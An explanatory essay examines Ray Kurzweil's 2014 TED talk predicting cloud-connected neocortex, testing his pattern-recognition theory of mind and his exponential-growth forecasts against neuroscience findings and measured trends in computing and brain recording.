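# Ray Kurzweil's TED2014 talk "Get ready for hybrid thinking"

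## What did Kurzweil say in the talk, and where did the argument come from?

In March 2014 the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil spoke in Vancouver at TED2014, the thirtieth-anniversary conference of the TED lecture organization. TED lists his talk, *Get ready for hybrid thinking* (2014), at nine minutes and 35 seconds. Kurzweil predicted that in the 2030s people will extend their brains with computing power from the cloud, meaning remote computers reached over a network. He expected this to bring a leap in culture and technology like the one that followed the growth of the human brain.

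The neocortex, the part of the brain Kurzweil had in mind, is the thin, folded outer layer that only mammals have. It takes part in perception, planning and language. A brain-computer interface, which records or stimulates neural activity to connect a brain with a computer, would link it to the cloud. Kurzweil is best known for forecasting the Singularity, his name for the point when merging with AI multiplies human intelligence beyond what we can now foresee. He expects it in 2045. He did not use the word at TED, but the cloud connection is a stage on the way there. In *Gazing into the Future with Ray Kurzweil*, a later interview for the radio show StarTalk, he said intelligence would increase a billionfold by 2045.

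Kurzweil, born in 1948, made his name with machines that recognize patterns. In the 1970s his company developed software that could read print in any ordinary typeface. He had no clear use for it until he sat next to a blind man on a plane, he said in *Ray Kurzweil Speaks to Intel STS 2014 Finalists* (2014). He then combined the software with a scanner and synthetic speech to make a reading machine for the blind. He worked on commercial speech recognition in the 1980s and later wrote books about the future, including *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012) reported his announcement that December that he was joining Google as a director of engineering, to help turn "unrealistic" visions into reality. When he spoke at TED, he was leading a Google team working on machine intelligence and language understanding.

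### The talk in order

Kurzweil began his talk with the first mammals, 200 million years ago. Their neocortex was the size and thickness of a postage stamp, wrapped around a walnut-sized brain, and it let them invent new behaviors. For example, a mouse fleeing a predator might find its path blocked and try another way around. If that works, the mouse remembers it, and other mice that were watching can copy it. Non-mammals, he said, had fixed behaviors and needed perhaps a thousand lifetimes to evolve a new one. That was fast enough when significant environmental change took 10,000 years.

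An extinction 65 million years ago then killed the dinosaurs and, by Kurzweil's figure, 75 percent of animal and plant species. Mammals took over the vacant niche. Their bodies grew, their brains grew faster, and the neocortex grew faster still, folding to gain surface area. The human neocortex makes up 80 percent of the brain and, spread flat, is about the size of a table napkin. The older brain still supplies our drives, but the neocortex redirects them, so an urge for conquest may lead someone to write a poem, create an app or give a TED talk.

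Kurzweil described the neocortex as a set of modules, each of which can learn, remember and carry out a pattern. He said he had counted about 300 million of them, but did not say how. They form a hierarchy, which he explained with the word "apple." Some modules respond only to the crossbar of a capital A. When they detect one, they send a high probability up to the next level, where other modules recognize the whole letter. At a higher level, a module recognizes the word. Signals also travel down. Once the "apple" module has received A-P-P-L, it signals to the modules for E that an E is likely. Those modules then lower their threshold and accept as an E a sloppy shape they would ordinarily reject.

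Five levels higher, modules combine the senses, recognizing from a certain fabric, voice and perfume that his wife has come into the room. Modules for irony, humor and beauty are ten levels above that, probably in the frontal cortex. Kurzweil said the complexity lies in the hierarchy beneath these modules, and that the modules themselves are no more sophisticated than the others. This later allows him to treat extra neocortex as simply more of the same.

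Kurzweil supported this account with one case from surgery. Surgeons kept a 16-year-old girl awake during an operation so they could talk to her, and she laughed whenever they stimulated certain small points on her neocortex. They first suspected a reflex, but then realized that she was finding everything funny, including the surgeons "just standing around." Kurzweil took this to mean that they had hit the points that detect humor.

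Kurzweil then turned from brains to computers, which in his view were beginning to master language with techniques similar to the neocortex's. Since the 1990s he had worked on hierarchical hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer a hidden sequence, such as words, from an observed one, such as sounds, at several levels at once. His main example was Watson, the IBM system that had scored more on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* than the two best human players combined. Given the clue "a long, tiresome speech delivered by a frothy pie topping," Watson answered "What is a meringue harangue?" and the humans missed it. Within five to ten years, between 2019 and 2024, he expected search engines to read and understand the web's billions of pages. Google would then tell a user named Mary, without being asked, that research published 13 seconds ago had solved a problem with her dietary supplement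 that she had mentioned a month before.

Kurzweil then made the forecast that gives the talk its title. He said that in 20 years nanobots, robots small enough to enter the brain through its capillaries, would connect the neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud. He compared this with a phone, which contains one computer but can use 10,000 for a second or two when a search requires it. He also acted out a scene in which he sees Chris Anderson, TED's curator, coming toward him and has three seconds to think of something clever to say. His 300 million modules aren't enough, so he calls up a billion more from the cloud.

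Thinking would then be a hybrid of biological and non-biological thinking. Kurzweil expected the non-biological part to grow exponentially under his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. He closed by comparing this change to one two million years ago, when our ancestors developed large foreheads and, behind them, more neocortex. He called the additional neocortex "the enabling factor" for inventing language, art, science and technology. He predicted that over the next few decades we would expand the neocortex again, this time without a skull to limit it, and make another such leap.

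### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Kurzweil told all this as a story, so the steps need pulling apart. A fair reconstruction has six premises.

1. Humans do their thinking in the neocortex. He asserted this, with the evolutionary story and the 80 percent figure as illustration.
2. The neocortex is a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern-recognizing modules, and its highest regions differ from the rest in position, not in kind. He offered some evidence: the girl who laughed, and the general remark that brain data and scanning resolution were doubling every year. The number and the sameness of the modules he only asserted.
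3. More neocortex made language, art, science and technology possible. He pointed out that other primates have slanted brows and that no other species has done these things. That the extra quantity was what mattered, he asserted.
4. Computers can do the kind of work that the neocortex does. Watson was his evidence, and a real performance. The similarity between its techniques and the brain's he asserted.
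5. By the mid-2030s nanobots will connect the neocortex to a synthetic one. He named a trend, the shrinking of technology, and gave no figures for it and no account of how a nanobot would exchange signals with neurons.
6. The synthetic part will grow exponentially and without limit. He cited his own law and left it there.

Conclusion: expanding the neocortex through the cloud will bring another qualitative leap in culture and technology.

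Kurzweil offers less support as his argument moves from the past into the future, which is perhaps to be expected in a talk of nine and a half minutes. The most important step, though, concerns the past. He argues that because more neocortex once led to language, art and science, still more will lead to something comparably new. This is an inference from a single case. It assumes that the added quantity made the difference, rather than a change in how the tissue was wired, and that synthetic neocortex will add the same sort of thing that the larger forehead did. Kurzweil also calls the added quantity an "enabling factor", which is weaker than his conclusion, because a factor can be necessary for a leap without being enough to produce one.

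It is also possible to accept Kurzweil's prediction of a connection without accepting his prediction of a leap, or the reverse. Someone might believe the nanobots will work but doubt that a billion extra modules would do more than speed up everyday conversation. Someone else might agree that more neocortex would transform us, but doubt that nanobots in the capillaries will ever provide it.

The phone comparison doesn't explain why someone who already has the machine should connect it to their brain. Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who hosts StarTalk, asked Kurzweil about this. Kurzweil answered that a direct link is a much faster interface, since fingers are slow and reading a long novel takes months. His case for a direct link is therefore partly about bandwidth, an argument he left out at TED.

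### Where the ideas came from

Almost nothing in the talk was new. Kurzweil told the audience that fifty years earlier he had written a paper describing the brain as a hierarchy of modules. He was 14, according to Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*, an account of a television interview from December 2012, and the paper proposed that the brain is essentially a pattern recognizer. He followed it with a computer program that found patterns in existing melodies and used them to compose new ones. The program made him a finalist in the 1965 Science Talent Search, a national contest for high-school students, and President Lyndon Johnson congratulated him at the White House. This explains his aside at TED that the paper had led him to meet the president. Society for Science reported that he told the contest's 2014 finalists, in the same month as the TED talk,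 that the project had grown out of a contrast between people, who recognize patterns, and computers, which use logic.

Kurzweil admitted that there was "very little to go on" when he formed his theory as a teenager in the 1960s. Its thesis has stayed the same through half a century of neuroscience, either because he made a remarkably good guess or because he has fitted whatever was found into his theory. Kurzweil took the first view and spoke of a "plethora of evidence."

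The talk's direct source is Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind*, published in November 2012, where he named the idea the pattern recognition theory of mind. *How to Make a Mind* (Kurzweil, 2013), an excerpt in the magazine *The Futurist*, already contains the ending of the talk: the 300 million recognizers, the large forehead as an evolutionary innovation, and the extra neocortex in the cloud, with "no natural limits" and billions or trillions of recognizers to draw on. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), a Fortune interview about the book, he said that each module has roughly 100 neurons and that the whole neocortex runs one algorithm. He added that this ran against the spirit of much of neuroscience, where many researchers suppose that different regions run different algorithms, a disagreement he did not mention in the talk.

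Kurzweil also described Watson more favorably on stage than in the book excerpt. In the talk, he called it an example of computers "actually understanding human language." In the excerpt, he had written that Watson's language skills were somewhat below those of an educated human, and that it won by combining them with a machine's perfect recall. Watson could not work out the themes of a novel without borrowing from other people's discussions of the book. Kurzweil also left other arguments for a synthetic neocortex out of the talk: electronic circuits run millions of times faster than biological ones, one digital neocortex can pass a learned skill to another in seconds, and a person could back up the digital part of their mind.

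Kurzweil had discussed nanobots before this talk. In a December 2012 radio interview on the site of KCUR (2012), a public station in Kansas City, he described devices small enough for the bloodstream that would act as "gateways from the brain to the cloud." Scientific American gave his date for technology the size of a blood cell as the 2030s and 2040s. In TED's summary of his first talk there, *The accelerating power of technology* (2005), nanobots are "operating your consciousness" by the 2020s. The wording is TED's and may not match his exactly, but the date appears to have slipped by about a decade in nine years.

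### Reception at TED and in the press

Reporters in Vancouver also had Edward Snowden to cover. The former intelligence contractor, who had leaked details of American surveillance, had appeared by telepresence robot, and a deputy director of the National Security Agency had replied by video. In *At TED, miracles and fears*, for CNN, Galant (2014) gave Kurzweil one uncritical sentence, followed by one on the technologist Nicholas Negroponte's prediction that people would learn Shakespeare by swallowing a pill. In *Dispatch from TED*, for *Fortune*, Lashinsky (2014) added only "Whoa" to a one-sentence summary of Kurzweil's idea.

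TED's coverage was friendly. Gnome Mag's *The hierarchy in your brain* (2014) carried a report from the conference that called the theory "new (kind of old)," and within days TED's *26 ideas from the future* (2014) reprinted the nanobot passage with the Chris Anderson scene. Both CNN and TED got the mechanism slightly wrong. CNN's Galant wrote that nanobots would connect the brain's capillaries to the cloud, but in the talk the nanobots only use the capillaries to enter the brain. TED's reprint dropped a few words, so it connected "our synthetic neocortex and the cloud" and left out the biological brain.

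The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher presented a rival view of the brain on the same program. She described brain regions with specific functions, including one devoted solely to thinking about what someone else is thinking. She compared the brain to a Swiss Army knife, according to the MIT Alumni Association's *MIT All-Stars Shine at TED's 30th*. Her view is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's idea that the neocortex runs one algorithm throughout. Lashinsky covered both talks but did not mention this tension.

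Published criticism of the talk itself is hard to find. The best-known objections are to other works, most of them earlier. In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's forecast that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain by about 2030. Reviewers of *How to Create a Mind*, including the philosopher Colin McGinn and the psychologist Gary Marcus, criticized its theory of mind. Most of those objections also apply to the talk, because Kurzweil repeated the theory and the forecasts there with little change.

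The nearest thing to a reply is the StarTalk episode from about 2015. Kurzweil repeated almost every point of the argument, including the one about large foreheads, and Marcus, the studio guest, responded to the recording. Marcus objected to the precision of Kurzweil's claims. He said of the 300 million modules, "We don't even know what the number is to count," and he thought a scientist should give a range of dates rather than a single year. He accepted that some neural interfaces already worked, but said nobody knew how to read a sentence out of a brain. He disagreed with Kurzweil about the structure of the mind and the dates, but much less about where the technology was heading, since he and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had themselves written that nanobots would probably be in the brain in 50 years.

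## Does the neocortex work the way he described?

Kurzweil's conclusion depends on the neocortex being made of one kind of repeated part, because only then would a synthetic extension add more of the same. In *How to Create a Mind*, he described that part and how it works in more detail than he could in a nine-minute talk.

### From a crossbar to an apple

In the "apple" example, the brain recognizes strokes, then letters, then the word, and some strokes count for more than others. In a passage of his 2013 review that Berfrois' *Mind Out* reprinted, Colin McGinn described this as analysis into parts and wholes, in which the brain has to recognize the parts before the whole.

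Laub (2012), in *Book Review*, gives more detail, with page numbers. Each pattern is an ordered list of other patterns. The levels are conceptual, since the neocortex is only one recognizer thick. A "higher" recognizer is one that sits further along a chain of connections. Genes fix the wiring inside each recognizer, and learning changes the connections between recognizers.

The signal that travels back down, telling the E recognizers to expect an E, is the cleverest part of the scheme. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what it does. Take some invented numbers. A reader comes across a smudge that is three times as likely to appear if the writer meant an E as if the writer meant another letter. Without any context, the probability of an E might be 0.12, roughly its share of the letters in English text. The smudge raises that to

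(3 × 0.12) / (3 × 0.12 + 1 × 0.88) ≈ 0.29

which is too low to call it an E. If the reader has already seen A-P-P-L, the starting probability might be 0.9, and the same smudge gives

(3 × 0.9) / (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.96

Kurzweil's "lowered threshold" amounts to the same thing. Suppose the E recognizer fires whenever an E is more likely than not. Without context, it fires only if the shape favors E by more than 7.3 to 1. After A-P-P-L, it fires even if the shape favors other letters by almost 9 to 1. The shape of a neatly written Y favors Y by much more than that, so people can still read "apply."

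This is a sensible way to read bad handwriting, but that doesn't establish whether the neocortex does it with 300 million copies of one circuit.

### The module count

Kurzweil told the TED audience that he had "actually counted" the modules, but the passage Laub quotes from the book shows that he calculated their number. He multiplied half a million cortical columns by 60,000 neurons each to get 30 billion neurons, then divided by 100, which he assumed as "a rough estimate" of the neurons in each recognizer.

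Kurzweil's figure of 30 billion neurons is probably too high. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, gives 16 billion for the whole cerebral cortex and cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. At 100 neurons per module, those averages would make 102, 165 and 210 million modules. The highest count for any individual was 32 billion, so Kurzweil's figure might be right for an exceptional brain.

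The usual figure of 16 billion comes from Azevedo and colleagues (2009), who broke down the brains of four men into suspensions of cell nuclei and counted samples. Goriely (2024) calculated in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that such a small sample can only place the average for the whole male brain between 73 and 99 billion neurons. A second team's five female brains gave a range of 61 to 73 billion, which barely overlaps the male range.

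The figure of 100 neurons per module is even less certain. With 40 neurons per module, 16 billion neurons would make 400 million modules. Kurzweil's argument would still hold if his count were off by half, but not if the modules didn't exist.

### One circuit or many

Kurzweil got the idea of cortical columns from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons above and below one another responded to the same kind of stimulus, and the responses changed abruptly about every half millimeter sideways. Other researchers found similar columns in vision and hearing, and *The life of the cortical column* traces how Mountcastle came to regard the column as the elementary unit of the whole cortex. *Columnar connectome* (2019) still defends that view, citing a large literature, much of it on vision in monkeys.

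But nobody can find the edges of the columns. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) explains that stained tissue shows no boundary where the responses change. Mountcastle then proposed a smaller unit, the minicolumn, arguing that its vertical connections were stronger than its horizontal ones. Better methods contradicted this. In one example, 90 percent of the synapses, the junctions between neurons, were with cells more than a tenth of a millimeter from the minicolumn. Horton and Adams, in a 2005 review of fifty years of work, came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function." Douglas and Martin (2007) wrote that the idea of one repeated circuit was about a century old and that the circuit itself had proved elusive.

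Better evidence for a small repeated unit came from Perin, Berger and Markram, in *A synaptic organizing principle for cortical neuronal groups* (2011). They recorded from pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the neocortex, and found that they form groups of a few dozen. The more neighbors two cells shared, the more likely they were to be connected. The groups looked alike from animal to animal, so the team concluded that experience had not formed them, and speculated that they were "Lego-like building blocks of perception." The follow-up *Computing the size and number of neuronal clusters in local circuits* reported that the synapses within a group are already close to full strength, which makes them poor places to store new memories. This fits Kurzweil's claim that learning happens between recognizers. But the cells in a group typically sit more than a tenth of a millimeter apart,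 with cells from other groups between them. The team also studied only one cell type in one of the six layers, and had not observed a group recognizing anything.

Christof Koch rejected the LEGO comparison when he reviewed the book for *Science* in 2013. Brains "are not assembled out of billions of identical LEGO blocks," he wrote in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*. They contain hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell with elaborate wiring rules. Koch also noted that Kurzweil had mistaken the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, for cortex.

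Seven months after the talk, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, named Kurzweil among those who believe the cortex repeats a single computation, and listed reasons to doubt it. Pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, have up to 23 times as many spines, the small bumps that receive signals, as those in the primary visual area. Neighboring neurons in frontal cortex connect to each other more often, and their activity persists longer after a stimulus ends. The mix of inhibitory cells, which quiet other neurons, also differs. Marcus and colleagues suggested that the cortex might contain a set of different circuits, some for recognizing patterns, mostly in sensory areas, and others for tasks such as working memory or putting events in order.

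Kurzweil's best reply is plasticity. In people blind from birth, the visual cortex becomes active during some verbal tasks, which suggests that one region can take over another's function. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted visual signals in young animals to the auditory cortex, which learned to process them. Marcus and colleagues answered that the rerouting had only worked between primary sensory areas, which may well resemble one another, and that the resulting vision had defects. They knew of no successful attempt to reroute vision to the prefrontal cortex. This is a fair answer to Sur's experiments, but a weaker one to the evidence from blind people, because language is very different from vision.

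Whether the neocortex runs a single algorithm depends largely on what counts as a different one. Two regions could differ 23-fold in their spines and still learn by the same rule, much as one program can run with different settings. Marcus and colleagues showed that the tissue varies, but called their own list of computations a preliminary guess. Kurzweil presented the uniform algorithm as settled. The evidence doesn't refute it, but gives little reason to believe in it.

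His hierarchy has firmer support, at least for sensory processing. In *How deep is the brain?*, Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023) argued that hierarchy is only part of how the cortex works. Under their "shallow brain hypothesis", cortical areas at every level also exchange signals directly with structures beneath the cortex, so much processing may run in parallel through short loops. If so, a neocortex without those structures would lack some of what the brain uses to think.

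In April 2025, the MICrONS consortium published the most detailed map so far, which shows the wiring of about a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex. The map contains some 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, and the researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. Neurons with similar responses tended to connect to each other, within and between visual areas, which is the sort of general rule Kurzweil would hope for. But inhibitory cells connected selectively to particular types of cells, which fits Koch's picture. The map covers only visual areas, so it can't show whether the frontal cortex is wired the same way.

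### Marcus's review and the quarrel over neurons

Gary Marcus had already criticized the theory in 2012 in his *New Yorker* review of the book, *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*. He thought that only the theory's name was new. The neocognitron, a computer model of vision from 1980, was similar in spirit, and the engineer Jeff Hawkins had been promoting an even more similar idea. In 1981, the psychologists McClelland and Rumelhart had even used Kurzweil's kind of example, in a model of reading where words send signals back down to their letters. An old idea can still be right, so the theory's age mainly weakens the book's claim to reveal a secret.

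Marcus's demand for a working model is more serious. He argued that a theory like this has to be shown to work in a running program, and that the many programs built along similar lines had often performed poorly. He also thought that such recognizers could not understand language.

Marcus also complained that Kurzweil paid too little attention to psychology. Danaylov (2012), in *Gary Marcus on AI*, interviewed him about the review and reports his view that AI needs both neuroscience and psychology. The 2014 paper gives an example of what psychology might add. To understand a sentence, a person has to attach words to roles such as subject and object, which researchers call variable binding. Almost any noun can fill either role. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so recognizing the words isn't enough to tell the sentences apart. A recognizer for each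 whole sentence would be enough, but nobody could store one for every sentence they might hear. Marcus and colleagues describe several proposals for how the brain binds words to roles, but there is no agreement on which is right. Kurzweil's example of recognizing the word "apple" doesn't raise this problem, because the letters always come in the same order.

McGinn objected to the theory's scope and its language. He wrote that pattern recognition belongs to perception and has little to do with imagining, intending, feeling an itch or being in a mood. Kurzweil had an answer for some of this, since he treated memories as stored patterns that a stimulus or another thought can trigger, and he assigned basic drives to older parts of the brain. Imagination and reasoning are harder for his theory to explain. *Kurzweil's Phantasms*, published in First Things, made the related argument that a mechanism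 that puts together the letters P, E, A and R never gets beyond forming images.

McGinn objected to the language because, he argued, people recognize things and neurons don't. He called it "homunculism" to describe parts of the brain as if they were little people, and accused sober textbooks of it too. *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy* (Piippo, 2013) quotes his complaint that they routinely report that bits of the brain "send signals" and "receive messages." Prospect's *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"* (2013) made much the same complaint about Kurzweil.

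Joe Herbert, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at Cambridge, replied to McGinn's review in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May 2013. He called the review "devastating" and had no wish to defend Kurzweil, but he insisted that assemblies of neurons do recognize, read and understand. He wrote that the brain generates the mind as wings enable flight, even if nobody yet knows how. In his view, nerve cells process information because they send signals whose form determines how the receiving cells respond.

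McGinn used the comparison to argue the opposite, that neurons enable a person to think but don't think themselves, just as wings enable a bird to fly but the bird does the flying. He allowed that if some neural activity accompanies a person's thought about London, one could loosely call that activity a thought about London. But much neural activity accompanies no conscious thought, and he saw no excuse for describing that activity as reading or understanding.

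McGinn may be right about the words, but his objection matters little for the lower levels of the theory. The calculation for the smudged E works just as well if "recognizes" means only that a cell fires more readily after certain others have fired. The objection is more serious at the top of the hierarchy, where Kurzweil placed modules that say "That's funny." If "say" only means "fire," he hasn't explained what it is to find something funny.

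### The girl who laughed

His one piece of evidence for such modules was the 16-year-old who laughed during brain surgery. The case matches Fried and colleagues' *Electric current stimulates laughter* (1998), a report on a patient with epilepsy. Doctors were stimulating her brain to find the source of her seizures, and she laughed when they stimulated an area of the left frontal lobe about two centimeters square. A weak current made her smile, and a stronger one made her laugh heartily. She felt amused, and each time she attributed this to whatever was in front of her, such as a picture of a horse or the people in the room.

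Kurzweil was right that this was more than a reflex. But a detector responds to an input, and nobody tested whether these cells became active when she heard a joke. The doctors applied a current, which produced a smile, a laugh and a feeling. The patch lies in a region that helps to plan movements, close to sites involved in speech and in the use of the hands, so it could just as well help to produce laughter as detect humor. It was also far larger than one of Kurzweil's modules. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013) reports 4.63 billion neurons, which is an undercount, beneath 940 square centimeters of one hemisphere. At that density the patch would hold about 20 million neurons, or 200,000 of his modules.

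### Did more neocortex make the leap?

Kurzweil's evolutionary story has more errors than his account of the cortex. He said that animals without a neocortex could not invent or copy a behavior within a lifetime. But bumblebees can copy one another. Alem and colleagues (2016) trained some to pull a string for sugar water, and others learned to do it by watching them. The behavior then spread through the colony. Some non-mammals can also invent behaviors. Weir and colleagues (2002) described a New Caledonian crow that bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food.

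Kurzweil's claim that brains outgrew bodies after the extinction holds only for a later period. Bertrand and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, scanned fossil skulls and found that bodies grew faster than brains for roughly the first ten million years, so relative brain size fell. Brains, including the neocortex, grew faster than bodies only after that. The extinction itself is therefore a poor explanation for bigger brains.

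He also said, incorrectly, that other primates "don't have the frontal cortex." Semendeferi and colleagues (2002) found that it takes up a similar share of the cortex in humans and great apes. The prefrontal part may be somewhat larger in humans. Donahue and colleagues (2018) put its share of cortical gray matter at up to 1.2 times that of chimpanzees. Correcting the mistake strengthens his argument, because if apes have a frontal cortex too, the human one looks even more like an enlargement of something old.

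Evidence from Azevedo and colleagues also supports him. They found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so it looks like a scaled-up version of a common design. But size alone can't explain the leap. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than people do, yet whales have no science. People also had brains of roughly modern size for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone wrote anything down, so culture must have played a large part too.

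The neocortex also grew together with the rest of the brain. The human cerebral cortex contains about 19 percent of the brain's neurons, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives a similar share, 12 to 25 percent, for most mammals. Most of the other neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which grew along with the cortex. The one leap Kurzweil can point to therefore came when the whole brain expanded, while the cloud would extend only the neocortex.

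## Has information technology advanced as he said it would?

Even if a brain could use more neocortex, engineers would have to build it cheaply and find a way to connect it. Kurzweil relied on his law of accelerating returns for both. Exponential growth means growth by a steady percentage instead of a steady amount. If something doubles every d years, then after t years it has grown by

growth = 2^(t/d)

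Calling a trend exponential tells readers little until someone measures its doubling time. Over the 20 years the talk allowed for nanobots, a quantity that doubles every year grows about a millionfold, one that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold, and one that doubles every seven years grows about sevenfold.

Kurzweil hasn't always given the same growth rate. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), he said that information technology doubled in power every year and would grow a billionfold in 25 years. But 25 yearly doublings give only a 34-million-fold increase, and a billionfold increase would need a doubling every ten months. He may have been assuming that the doubling time shrinks. In a 2001 essay, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he claimed "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth" and expected 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first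 century. In 2024, however, he told Science Friday that technology had made the same exponential shift every year for 81 years, a steady rate that doesn't fit the earlier claim.

### Computing per dollar

The research group Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. It estimated that performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy nearly 3,000 times as much computing after 20 years. The estimate ranges from 36 to 66 percent a year, which would give a gain of between about 500 and 25,000 times over 20 years, far short of a million.

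A longer comparison gives a similar result. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016. Yearly doubling would have made that about 500 times. Growth has also been uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, which could have suggested that the law no longer held, but it then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

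Some measures have more than doubled each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the doubling time of the world's AI computing capacity at seven months, or growth by a factor of 3.3 a year. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, so spending must have grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year, which nobody can keep up for 20 years.

The price of a given result has also fallen quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a drop of at least tenfold in about two years. Chips alone can't explain either figure, so better software must account for much of the decline. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on difficult tests came from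 using more expensive models.

### Data about the brain

Kurzweil told the TED audience that the amount of data from neuroscience was doubling every year, and so was the spatial resolution of brain scanning "of all types." He gave no source for either claim.

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed 56 studies from five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, recalls that they expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands, so the forecast was good.

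The pace has picked up since. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) fitted newer data from electrodes and found a doubling time of 4.5 years, or 3.6 if progress is accelerating. Stevenson's own later analysis gave 4.5 to 5.6 years. For optical methods, which use a microscope to film neurons that glow when active, the doubling time was just under two years. Urai, Doiron and colleagues caution in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) that these methods give up some speed, clarity or depth to cover so many cells.

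Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, multiplied the number of neurons each method can sample by how often it can sample them. The result had risen about a hundredfold since 2008, or doubled every 2.6 years. Doubling every year would have raised it about 130,000-fold.

| Quantity | Doubling time (years) | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's yearly doubling | 1 | 1,000,000 |
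| AI computing per dollar (Epoch AI) | 1.7 | 3,000 |
| Neurons recorded optically (xcorr) | just under 2 | over 1,000 |
| Recording bandwidth (from Zanichelli and colleagues) | 2.6 | 200 |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, Stevenson's 2021 update | 4.5 to 5.6 | 12 to 22 |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, 2011 estimate | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The biggest recordings cover about a million neurons in a mouse, or 1 percent of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues write that in people, researchers can record only in clinical settings and from tiny volumes of the brain.

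Scanning resolution has done worse. Twelve yearly doublings since the talk would make scanners 4,096 times sharper, so a scanner that could resolve a millimeter in 2014 would now resolve about 0.00025 millimeters, which is much smaller than a neuron. In 2024 the French Iseult scanner, one of the most powerful for use on people, produced images with a resolution of 0.2 millimeters in slices a millimeter thick. Kurzweil may have meant the volume of the smallest visible spot. By that measure, the Iseult images are 25 times better than a one-millimeter cube, while ten years of doubling would have made them about 1,000 times better.

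The total amount of brain data may have grown faster, because wiring maps need so much storage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a map of one mouse brain would take up about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes). But such maps come from dead tissue, and a cloud neocortex would have to exchange signals with a living brain. The computing it needs is getting cheaper at roughly the pace Kurzweil described, while the ability to record neurons is improving more slowly.

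### The complexity brake

The best-known attack on the law is *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. MIT Technology Review published it in October 2011, more than two years before the TED talk. Allen and Greaves were responding to Kurzweil's prediction that the Singularity would arrive in 2045.

Allen and Greaves objected first that the law only describes past progress. Such laws "will work until they don't," they wrote, in a passage that alfin2200's *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints. They also argued that better hardware isn't enough, because running today's software faster won't make it smarter. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought that getting the software would require people to understand the brain scientifically, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch, and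 they expected none of these by 2045.

They doubted the first because of the "complexity brake." As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance makes the next one harder. The closer they look at the brain, the more variation they find among its circuits. Breakthroughs also come irregularly, and some overturn what researchers thought they had settled. knoxa's *Existential risk from AI* quotes their conclusion that the brake fundamentally slows progress toward understanding cognition.

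Copying the brain would run into the same problem, because a scan shows how the parts connect but not how they behave. Allen and Greaves compared this to simulating a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy. As for building intelligence from scratch, they thought AI programs were too narrow and brittle. The best medical programs contained an enormous amount of information about the human body, yet couldn't infer that a tightrope walker must have a great sense of balance.

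Kurzweil and Allen disagree about how much harder research becomes as knowledge grows. Let x be what researchers know. If knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, as Kurzweil believes, then dx/dt = kx, and x grows exponentially. Allen's complexity brake divides kx by a difficulty that rises with x. If the difficulty rises in proportion to x, the two effects cancel and knowledge grows linearly. Neither side measured how fast the difficulty rises. AI Impacts similarly complained that Allen's case needed comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI.

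### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine the following week. He opened *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) by complaining that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, although the title of Allen's essay played on it. He added that he had written the book to answer objections like Allen's, including the objection that software was "stuck in the mud" (Uncommonly Brilliant, *Kurzweil Responds*, 2011).

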